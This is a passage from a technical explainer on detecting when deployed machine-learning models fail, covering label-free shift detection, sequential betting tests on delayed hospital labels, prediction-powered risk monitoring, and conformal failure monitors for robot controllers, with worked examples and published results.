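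Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in a simplified model with two features. One feature determined the correct answer, and the other was only correlated with that answer. The thresholded estimate of accuracy was exact when only the strength of this correlation changed, but too high when the first feature's values covered a narrower range.

### Disagreement between plausible classifiers

Training data usually don't determine how a network will answer every input. If an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, the two copies may score equally well on familiar data but give different answers on unusual inputs. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the engineer can detect an error without knowing the correct answer.

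The simplest method trains two copies of a network separately on the same data and uses the share of new inputs on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by an average of 6.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 17.9 on Amazon product reviews. The two copies can make the same mistakes, which the method does not count.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate version, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It compares the deployed network with thousands of variants and is meant to raise an alarm only when accuracy falls. The original training data doesn't have to be kept where the network runs, which matters for hospitals because patient records are confidential.

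D3M first gives the network a Bayesian last layer, which computes an average and a spread for each class's score instead of a single number. Together these describe a range of scores that would be reasonable given the training data. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability averaged over this range.

Before release, D3M measures how much disagreement is normal:

1. It draws m inputs at random from held-out data, with replacement, so the same input can appear twice. It does not need their labels.
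2. For each input it draws 5,000 sets of scores from the last layer, turns each set into probabilities, and picks a class at random according to these probabilities. The k-th answers to all m inputs together act as the answers of one sampled classifier.
3. For each of the 5,000 sampled classifiers, it calculates the share of the m inputs on which the answer differs from the network's official answer, and it keeps the highest of these shares.
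4. It repeats the procedure 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 reference values.

In operation, D3M collects m new inputs and calculates their highest disagreement rate in the same way. It raises an alarm if this rate reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference values. With α = 0.10, about 90% of the reference values lie below this threshold. For example, if about 900 of the 1,000 reference values are below 16 disagreements in 50 inputs, D3M raises an alarm for a new batch with 21. If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will trigger an alarm by chance.

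The method should work because the correct rule, which gives the right answer for every input, makes no errors on the training data and so counts as one of the plausible classifiers. If the deployed network begins to fail, it disagrees with the correct rule more often. A search through all plausible classifiers would then find at least one whose disagreement with the network has grown.

This argument depends on the correct rule being the same in training and in operation, an assumption that Nguyen and colleagues state. It excludes concept shift, such as the change in the rule for who returns to hospital when the town closes its visiting service. The new rule may fit the old data badly, in which case it is not among the plausible classifiers. D3M also receives the same inputs in worlds A and B, so it has the same probability of raising an alarm in both.

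Even with an unchanged rule, the guarantees have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues proved them only for problems with two classes and for an idealised version of the method that searches all plausible classifiers. If the greatest disagreement between any of these classifiers and the deployed network is no higher on the new data than on the old, the detection rate falls to about the false-alarm rate. This is less likely when the deployed network is very accurate on its original data, because fewer classifiers then count as plausible.

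The practical version replaces the search with random draws of the scores, made separately for each input. This brings it closer to the confidence methods than the theory suggests. The draws use a temperature setting, which was 1 in the tests on heart disease, CIFAR and hospital data. At that setting, the probability that a sampled answer differs from the official one is one minus the network's confidence in the official answer. An input with a confidence of 0.99 produces a disagreement in 1% of the draws, whether the answer is right or wrong. D3M would therefore miss the pale malignancies too, unless the Bayesian layer gave them a lower confidence than an ordinary layer does.

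### How well D3M detected failures

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public data sets where they knew that accuracy falls on the new inputs. For heart disease, they trained the network on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then gave it data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newer photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and the new images came from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, by the number of new inputs in a batch.

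| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With batches of 50 inputs, a two-sample test on softmax outputs detected 46% of the shifted batches for heart disease, 12% for CIFAR-10.1 and 87% for Camelyon17. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but it has to retrain networks during operation, which requires the training data. For heart disease, a simpler method, a small classifier trained to tell the original patients from new ones, detected 98% of the batches.

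The results for small batches also varied a lot between repetitions. For heart disease with 50 inputs, the average was 69% and the standard deviation across ten trained networks was 33 percentage points. A hospital that trained a single network could therefore get a much better or worse monitor than the table suggests.

The false-alarm rate was below 10% in all these results because Nguyen and colleagues kept only monitors that met that limit on unshifted data, repeating the training until they had ten. An operator can run the same check before release. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose settings partly for a high detection rate on the shifted data, which an operator cannot do because the data from future failures does not exist yet. The detection rates are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

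The hospital data are a better test of whether D3M ignores harmless change. They cover more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, and the task is to predict who will die within 14 days. A network trained on earlier patients performed almost as well on those admitted in each half-year from 2018 to 2021. At α = 0.05, D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the methods it was compared with.

In a second experiment, the network learned only from patients aged 18 to 52 and then received a growing share of patients over 85. About 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The network's performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. Because all the methods succeeded here, D3M's advantage on these data is that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms over time.

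### Choosing a method

A two-sample test on the softmax outputs is the natural choice for detecting a damaged lens, a new scanner or a change in file format. It needs only outputs stored before release for comparison. An alarm should lead to an inspection even if accuracy has not yet fallen. In tabular data, attributions help to find the column responsible.

An operator deciding whether to keep a model in use needs to estimate its accuracy, and thresholded confidence provides an estimate with very little extra work. The operator should first test the method on earlier periods for which labels have since arrived. For example, if the estimate was off by 15 percentage points when a clinic began to see a new group of patients, the operator should not rely on it to keep the model in use when the next group arrives.

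D3M suits services where harmless change is common and each false alarm takes up a doctor's time. It requires a modified network, careful tuning and, on the evidence so far, batches of at least 100 inputs. At α = 0.10, a hospital that checks one batch a week should expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Checking repeatedly also requires statistical methods designed for repeated testing.

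If the correct answers may change, the operator needs information from outside the model. Someone at the hospital might know that the visiting service has closed. Otherwise, staff could phone 100 randomly chosen patients 30 days after discharge and compare the predictions with what happened. If accuracy had dropped from 90% to 70%, the measured accuracy would typically be within about five points of 70%, so staff could detect the failure a month after it began.

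## Detecting trouble when correct answers arrive late

Suppose the hospital phones ten randomly chosen patients a day, each 30 days after discharge. The labels are a month old, but they show directly whether the network was right, so they can reveal the concept shift that methods without labels miss. The hospital still has to decide how many errors justify an alarm.

### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

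Suppose the hospital tests each day's labels for an error rate above 10%, at a significance level of 5%. Even if the network is working normally, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

After 90 days it is 99%.

Many monitors instead repeat the test after every new label, using the last few hundred labels. Successive results are then similar, which slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a rolling test of this kind at the 5% level raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream.

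The hospital could divide the 5% among its daily tests, as the softmax method does among classes, but it would have to fix the number of tests in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also tried a division that allows unlimited tests, in which test number i gets 5% × 6/(π²i²). The first test gets 3% and the thirtieth only 0.003%. Such corrections make real failures harder to detect, because they don't account for how much tests on accumulating data overlap.

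### Betting against the error limit

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate below a chosen level α however often someone looks at the result. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one as a bet against the claim that the error rate is within its limit ε. The bettor starts with one unit of money, M₀ = 1. Let z be 1 if the next labelled prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each label changes the money to

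M_new = M_old × (1 + λ(z − ε))

where λ sets the size of the stake. M is the running evidence against the claim, and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

With a limit of 10% and λ = 2, a wrong prediction multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and a right one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Nine phone calls might go like this:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
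|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Evidence | 0.80 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 5.02 | 4.01 | 3.21 | 8.99 | 7.19 | 20.14 |

The ninth call takes the evidence past 20, so the monitor raises an alarm.

If exactly 10% of predictions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If fewer are wrong, the bettor loses money on average. A bettor who stops at the first alarm therefore ends with at most one unit on average. Let q be the probability that an alarm ever occurs. The evidence (the bettor's money) is at least 20 in every run with an alarm and never negative in the others, so its average is at least 20q. Hence 20q ≤ 1, so q, the false-alarm rate, is at most 5%.

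The stake may change after every label, as long as it depends only on earlier labels. This matters because the best stake depends on how far the error rate rises. If it rises to 30%, a stake of 2 leads to an alarm after about 20 labels. If it rises only to 15%, the same stake tends to lose money, and even the best constant stake, about 0.56, needs roughly 245 labels to reach an alarm.

The evidence also shrinks while the network works well. After 100 labels with 10% errors, it is about 0.00006, and a later rise to 30% errors would take about 84 labels to detect instead of 20. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. This weakens the guarantee, which now covers only the average time to a false alarm. That average is at least 1/α steps, or 20 days with one new test a day and a threshold of 20.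 A threshold of 1,000 extends this minimum to 1,000 days, and a rise to 30% errors then takes about 45 labels to detect.

This assumes that the chance of an error stays within the limit at every step, given what has happened so far. If errors cluster in a flu week, the test may raise an alarm even though the average error rate for the year is below 10%.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that a guarantee can fail badly when its assumption does not hold. Their monitor used a related bet to test whether a forecasting program's error scores were exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally probable. On artificial scores with this property, it raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data such as electricity use and road traffic, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed about 7. Drift cannot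 fully explain these alarms, because the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when the scores came from the program as it adapted itself. An operator should therefore run any such monitor on stored data from a healthy period and count the alarms before relying on it.

### Comparing current errors with errors before release

The hospital's limit of 10% was a given number. More often, an operator wants to know whether the model has become worse than it was before release, and a sample gives only an estimate of that earlier error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a way of tracking a deployed model's risk, meaning its average loss, that allows for uncertainty on both sides. The monitor raises an alarm when

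L > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence bound on the risk before release. L is a lower confidence bound on the average risk since monitoring began, and it holds at all times simultaneously. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases from before release put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was 5 points, so a network with a 10% error rate before release would trigger an alarm only once L passed 17.5%.

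This monitor does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then blurred the digits, drew zigzag lines over them or moved them within the image. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although the moved digits look the least damaged to a person.

The average error rate since monitoring began reacts slowly after a long healthy period. If a network gets 10% of its first 1,000 labelled cases wrong and 30% from then on, the average passes 15% only after another 334 labels. This delay would remain even if the error rates were known exactly, because the average still includes the earlier cases.

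A rise in errors also doesn't show what needs repair. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. The models were not neural networks, but the problem is general. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model predicts too few early repayments even if it still ranks the borrowers correctly. Xu tested the number of repayments separately from the relationship between scores and repayments, starting in January 2016 with a model that had not been retrained since 2015. The test on the number raised an alarm in January 2018, a reason to adjust the overall level of the predictions. In April 2018, another test detected a weaker relationship between scores and repayments, a reason to review the model itself.

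### How many labels a check needs

For a single check, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for any losses between 0 and 1. With n labels and an error probability δ, it is

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% one-sided confidence requires n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 labels, which takes two months at ten calls a day. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 2,400 labels, and a margin of one point about 15,000.

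Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible. If only about 10% of predictions are wrong, the losses vary much less, and the normal approximation gives the same margin with about 100 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the observed variance led to earlier alarms than Hoeffding's while still controlling false alarms.

The budget has to cover every group of patients in which the network might fail separately. In tests on language-model answers, Li simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected the decline, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests require a higher threshold, which goes from 20 to 200 with ten groups. At that threshold, detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 30% in one group takes about 35 labels from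 that group. If the ten daily calls are spread evenly over the groups, each group gets one label a day, so detection takes about 35 days.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by having another model guess the missing ones. At the hospital, their method, PPRM, might work as follows:

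1. A labelling model guesses the outcomes of 1,000 recent patients whom nobody has phoned. The hospital's network disagrees with these guesses in 18% of cases, so its estimated error rate is 18%.
2. The hospital checks the guesses on 100 patients it has phoned. The network disagrees with the guesses in 20 cases, but with the true outcomes in 30. The guesses therefore make the error rate look 10 points too low.
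3. The hospital adds this correction to the estimate, which gives 28%.

In general, the estimate is

η × (average estimated loss, unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × estimated loss), labelled cases

where η sets how much weight the guesses get. It was 1 in the example. If the phoned patients are a random sample, the guesses distort both groups equally on average, and the distortion cancels. This holds even in world B, where a labelling model trained on old records would not know that the visiting service had closed.

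The guesses help if they tend to identify the same errors as the labels. Suppose the labelling model flagged 20 errors among the 100 phoned patients, and 18 were real. The true and estimated losses then agree for 86 patients, so their difference varies less than the true loss does. The standard error of the estimate falls from 4.6 points to 3.8, the same as phoning about 145 patients without using guesses. If the guesses were unrelated to the real errors, the standard error would rise to 6.2 points. PPRM therefore adjusts η to recent data. In the example, the best η is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 3.6 points.

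PPRM averages these estimates over time and uses the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. Its guarantee on false alarms requires no assumption about the quality of the labelling model. But each estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the confidence bound. PPRM is faster than using labels alone only if the guesses reduce the variance enough to offset the looser bound.

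Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In one test, a network classified increasingly noisy photographs, and a larger network guessed the labels. In another, the small language model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions that became harder from step 200, and other language models guessed the labels. The table shows approximately how long the alarm took after the true risk passed the limit.

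| Task | Labels only | PPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying noisy photographs | 200 steps | 160 steps |
| Answering questions | 250 steps | 220 steps |

A method that used no labels raised no alarm in the photograph test. PPRM shortened the delay by 20% and 12%, a useful but modest improvement. In the question-answering test, the language model still answered about 3,500 questions after passing the limit and before the alarm.

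Better guesses led to earlier alarms. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, barely earlier than step 530 with labels alone.

These results allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, of which 20 percentage points applied to the data in service. In an approximate formula by Zhang and colleagues for a shift present from the start, the detection delay is proportional to the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability allowed for the data in service. Lowering δ from 20% to 4% would therefore double the delay.

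### When the labelling model changes

According to Li, companies commonly score their language-model products with another language model, the judge, and treat its scores as correct. If the judge's provider updates it without notice, the scores may fall even though the product is as good as before. PPRM, by contrast, compares the judge with true labels at every step, so a changed judge makes its estimates less precise but not biased.

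Li's solution uses a fixed set of answers that people have scored. The current judge scores the same answers at regular intervals, and a betting test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human ones has changed. The answers and the human scores stay the same, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap. If this test raises an alarm before the product's monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterward, the company attributes the problem to the judge.

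When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the test detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, the product's scores fell too, and the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The 10 errors show that the fixed answers need to be rescored often, because otherwise the product's monitor can raise its alarm long before the test on the judge does.

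### Labels only for cases the model selected

None of these methods corrects for labels that come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Suppose a bank's network blocks 100 of 10,000 card payments a week, and investigators check only those and find that 80 are fraudulent. Another 20 fraudulent payments pass unnoticed, so the network catches 80% of all fraud. Then criminals invent a scheme that the network does not recognise, and the number of fraudulent payments that pass rises to 120 a week. The investigators still find 80 frauds among 100 blocked payments, but the network now catches only 40% of all fraud.

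To detect the change, the bank has to check a random sample of the payments that the network let through. More labels of the same kind would not reveal it. Nor would PPRM, because its correction requires labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. If the bank checks 300 of the 9,900 payments, each one stands for 33, so four frauds in the sample suggest about 132 among the 9,900. A betting test with a limit of 0.2% for missed fraud would need about 260 such checks to detect the rise to 1.2%.

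A lender can get repayment labels for applicants it would normally reject only by lending to a few of them at random and accepting the losses. Predictions can also change the outcome. If the hospital sends a nurse to every patient who the network predicts will return, and the visit prevents the return, the prediction is counted as an error even though it was useful. Withholding visits from a random group would solve the statistical problem, but those patients may need the help.

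### Harm before the first label

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. In medicine it can last months or years. Banks also need time to validate a new model, and with both delays, six months or more can pass between first suspecting a problem and confirming it.

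At the hospital, the blind period lasts 30 days. If 50 patients leave each day, 1,500 have gone home before the first label arrives for a patient discharged after the visiting service closed. At an error rate of 30%, the network was wrong about 450 of them, 300 more than at 10%. With ten calls a day and a threshold of 1,000, the betting test needs about five more days. Doubling the number of calls would save two or three days out of 35.

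Using each outcome as soon as it is known biases the result. A patient who returns on day 4 is labeled that day, but a patient who stays at home has no label until day 30. The earliest labels are therefore all returns, and each return the network did not predict counts as an error, while its correct predictions of "no return" are not yet counted. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments, where a treatment can affect which outcomes have arrived by a given date. The hospital should score all patients discharged on the same day together, once they have all reached day 30.

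The hospital can, however, choose an earlier outcome that is equally available for every patient. Its admission records show which patients came back within seven days, except those who went to another hospital. Suppose that 45 of the 50 patients discharged each day are predicted not to return, and that the share of them who come back within a week rises from 2% to 6% when the visits stop. A betting test with a threshold of 1,000 needs about 260 patients, or six days of discharges, to detect this rise. The alarm would then come about 13 days after the closure instead of 35, and about 1,100 fewer patients would be sent home in the meantime based on a failing network's predictions.

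## Robot monitors calibrated on successful runs

The outcome of a robot's run is known much sooner than a hospital patient's, often within a minute, but by then the robot may already have broken a cup. A monitor for a learned controller therefore has to raise its alarm during the run, using only what the sensors and the controller produce at each step. Engineers can still calibrate the monitor on earlier runs whose outcomes they know, and several recent monitors use only the successful ones.

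### Why failed runs are hard to collect

A classifier that separates failed runs from successful ones needs many examples of both, but a good robot rarely fails. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot folding a towel succeeded in 96% of 50 runs, which left two failures to learn from. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking more failures endangers the robot and its surroundings.

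Failures also vary a lot. When a simulated robot had to put a square nut on a peg, the same controller dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it on the peg at various angles, or never picked it up. A classifier that has seen some of these failures may not recognise the others. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected about 2,000 runs in two hours by having the robot reset the scene itself, but a robot cannot do this after breaking an object such as a cup.

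Successful runs are a by-product of testing before release. They show what a normal run looks like, so a monitor can score how far a new run departs from them and treat a large departure as a sign of failure.

### A threshold from twenty successful runs

Suppose a monitor scores each step of a run, giving higher scores to more unusual steps, and raises an alarm the first time a score passes a threshold. Whether a run triggers an alarm then depends only on its highest score. An engineer has 20 successful runs, records the highest score of each, and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

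Conformal prediction, a method that sets limits from ranked scores, puts the threshold at the 19th smallest of the 20 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes the 20th or 21st place, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With the 18th smallest score as the threshold, the probability would be 3/21, or 14%, which is too high.

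For n successful runs and a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The rule works for any score, whatever its distribution, as long as the new run and the old ones are exchangeable.

With five runs, the formula gives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, which rounds up to 6, but there is no sixth score to use as the threshold. Using the highest of the five scores limits the false-alarm rate only to 1/6, or about 17%. Limiting it to 10% takes at least nine successful runs, 5% takes at least 19, and 1% takes at least 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used the minimum of 19 successful runs per task for the 5% level, so its threshold was the highest of the 19 scores.

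With only the minimum of 19 calibration runs, the monitor's false-alarm rate depends heavily on chance. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that such a guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, not for each set. If all 19 runs have low scores, the threshold will be too low. There is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 fall within the lowest 90% of scores, which would give the monitor a false-alarm rate above 10%, or more than twice the 5% target.

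The engineer also has to know that the calibration runs succeeded. If three of the 20 runs were silent failures and had the three highest scores, the 19th smallest score would belong to a failed run. The monitor would miss any later failure with a lower score.

### A threshold that changes during the run

A robot's scores often rise and fall during a normal run. Suppose the average score is 2 while the arm crosses the table and 10 while the gripper closes around the cup. A constant threshold has to lie above 10, perhaps at 13. A score of 9 during the crossing would then raise no alarm, although it is far above normal for that moment.

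One possible remedy is a separate threshold for each step, set so that 10% of successful runs exceed it at that step. Römer and colleagues tried thresholds of this kind and point out that the guarantee does not cover them. A run with many steps has many chances to exceed a threshold, just as the hospital's daily tests gave it many chances of a false alarm.

Xu and colleagues use a band that changes over time but keeps the guarantee for the whole run:

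1. They split the successful runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, they calculate the average score μ at each moment t, and a width s that can be larger at moments when successful runs differ more.
3. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from the average curve at any moment, measured in units of s.
4. They rank these deviations and choose a limit h, as in the example with 20 runs.
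5. The monitor raises an alarm when the score at moment t exceeds μ(t) + h · s(t).

If the width is 1 during the crossing and 2 during the grasp, and h is 3, the threshold is 5 during the crossing and 16 during the grasp. The score of 9 during the crossing now raises an alarm. The ranking argument still works because step 3 reduces each run to a single number.

Only the second group counts towards the minimum number of runs. That minimum is 19 for a 5% false-alarm rate, but five of the eight calibrations Xu and colleagues list for their real robot had only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, even setting the threshold at the largest deviation only limits the false-alarm rate to 1/13, or 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar band without the correction for small samples, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

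A changing threshold also assumes that successful runs keep roughly the same timetable. If the robot grasps a drawer handle at second 5 in one run and at second 20 in another, the average curve describes neither. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, kept a constant threshold because their runs varied greatly in length. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) extends shorter runs by repeating their final score, which makes all runs equally long but does not line up the grasps.

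### How FAIL-Detect turns camera images into a score

The monitor's quality depends mainly on the score used with the band. FAIL-Detect, built by Xu and colleagues, scores how unusual the robot's current observation is. An encoder network condenses the camera images into a list of numbers, and the system adds the robot's position readings to the list. The list then has 274 numbers in the simplest simulated tasks and 6,732 in one of the real ones.

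To judge whether such a list is unusual, the monitor needs a density model, which estimates how common each kind of observation is in successful runs. Calculating a density directly is difficult with so many numbers. The preferred score in FAIL-Detect, called logpZO, avoids most of this calculation with a network that learns to turn observations into random noise:

1. In training, the network receives mixtures O + s(Z − O). O is an observation from a successful demonstration, Z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and s lies between 0 and 1. The network f learns to predict the difference Z − O.
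2. In operation, it receives a new observation O with s = 0, and the monitor adds the prediction to the observation to estimate the noise: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
3. The score is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Ẑ.

The estimated noise consists of small numbers when the observation is familiar, but large ones when it is unfamiliar, because the prediction then tends to be wrong. If the noise had only two numbers, an estimate of (0.3, −0.5) would give a score of 0.34, and (2.9, −4.0) would give about 24.

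Random network distillation is an alternative that does not estimate a density. It uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on data from successful demonstrations. Their outputs agree closely on familiar data but tend to differ more on unfamiliar data, which the second network was not trained on, so the difference serves as the score. In FAIL-Detect, this method takes both the observation and the planned actions as input, whereas logpZO takes only the observation.

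### How well FAIL-Detect worked

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including these two, on four simulated tasks and two real ones. The simulated robots put a nut on a peg, moved a can to a bin, handed a hammer from one arm to the other, and assembled a frame from several parts. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised a camera 10 centimetres mid-run, as if someone had bumped it.

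The real robot had two arms. In one task it folded a red towel twice and pushed it to the corner of the table, and in the other it righted a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white cleaning towel with a green one. They used up to 2,000 test runs per setting in simulation and up to 50 on the robot.

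They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. An alarm that goes off at random gets 50%. The best score in each setting reached an average of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, for example, a balanced accuracy of 76% means that the monitor detects 57% of failures. An operator who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because the best score differed between settings, though logpZO was best most often.

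The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or the second fold of the towel failing. But Xu and colleagues noticed that the scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A towel folded in the wrong place might leave those readings unchanged.

FAIL-Detect was also fast, taking 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step to calculate logpZO. STAC, an earlier method that compares the controller's successive plans, took 1.45 seconds on the same hardware because it generated 256 plans at every step. Xu and colleagues considered this too slow for the real robot and tested STAC only in simulation.

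### Sentinel's two checks

STAC is one half of Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built. It relies on the overlap between the successive plans that many learned controllers make. For example, a controller might plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight, and then plan 16 more. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, so the two sets should agree if the controller is working properly.

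STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two collections, because comparing just two plans would cause false alarms. Many controllers draw each plan at random from a range of reasonable ones, so if the arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, one plan may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. The distance is small if half of the plans go left both times, and large if almost all of them went left before and almost all go right now.

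STAC adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold. The distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and the engineer can calibrate the threshold using only the final total from each successful run.

This catches erratic behaviour, such as an arm that jerks between two plans. It cannot catch a robot that steadily carries out a bad plan or stands still, because its successive plans agree. For such failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response.

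The table shows results for each half alone and for Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either half does. Each cell gives the share of failures detected, then the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Task and main type of failure | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Closing a box, no progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
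| Covering an object, no progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

In the third row, the robot consistently put the cover in the wrong place, and STAC missed 88% of the failures. The vision-language model caught most of the ones STAC missed. Combining the two detects more failures in every row, but it also produces the false alarms of both detectors, and the conformal guarantee covers only the false alarms from STAC.

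The chair results come from ten successful and ten failed runs, so a single run changes a rate by 10 points. The researchers set the threshold using only ten other successful runs, too few for the 5% level they chose. The vision-language model also needed tuning. On the covering task, GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 95% of successful runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 16%. Agia and colleagues reached the 7% in the table by combining Claude's answers to several prompts. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Agia (2026) also warns in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that some failures may involve neither erratic behaviour nor lack of progress.

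### Why the teams' results differ

STAC looks much weaker in the tests by Xu and colleagues. In the peg task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms for failed runs came after 352 steps on average, by which time the length of the run alone would have shown that something was wrong.

Part of the difference is that Xu and colleagues ran STAC without the vision-language model, to keep the monitor as close to real time as possible. Their results therefore do not measure the whole of Sentinel, which relies on the vision-language model to detect failures in which the controller's plan stays consistent.

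The running total explains much of the delay. If the distance between plans is about 1 at every step, successful runs last about 150 steps, and the threshold is 180, then any run longer than 180 steps triggers an alarm, even if the plans agree as well as usual. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over recent steps only, and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a threshold that changed during the run, its alarms in the peg task came after an average of 119 steps instead of 352. Its accuracy improved in five of eight settings and got worse in three.

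Römer and colleagues tested both methods against their own monitor, FIPER. It raises an alarm only when two conditions both hold: recent observations are unfamiliar, as measured by random network distillation, and the controller's sampled plans are unusually scattered. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task | logpZO | STAC | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 67% | 48% | 66% |
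| Stacking blocks, simulated | 69% | 66% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, simulated | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel, real | 65% | 67% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair, real | 92% | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 69% | 68% | 78% |

On average, logpZO and STAC perform equally well, but which does better depends on the task. STAC detected failures no better than chance in the block-sorting task. In the task with the T-shaped block, its balanced accuracy was 71% here, on test data from a study in which Agia and colleagues had reported above 90%. Römer and colleagues averaged over ten threshold levels and chose each method's settings to reward early alarms, which may explain some of the gap. FIPER also had the advantage of a comparison designed by its own developers, as did FAIL-Detect and Sentinel in their tests.

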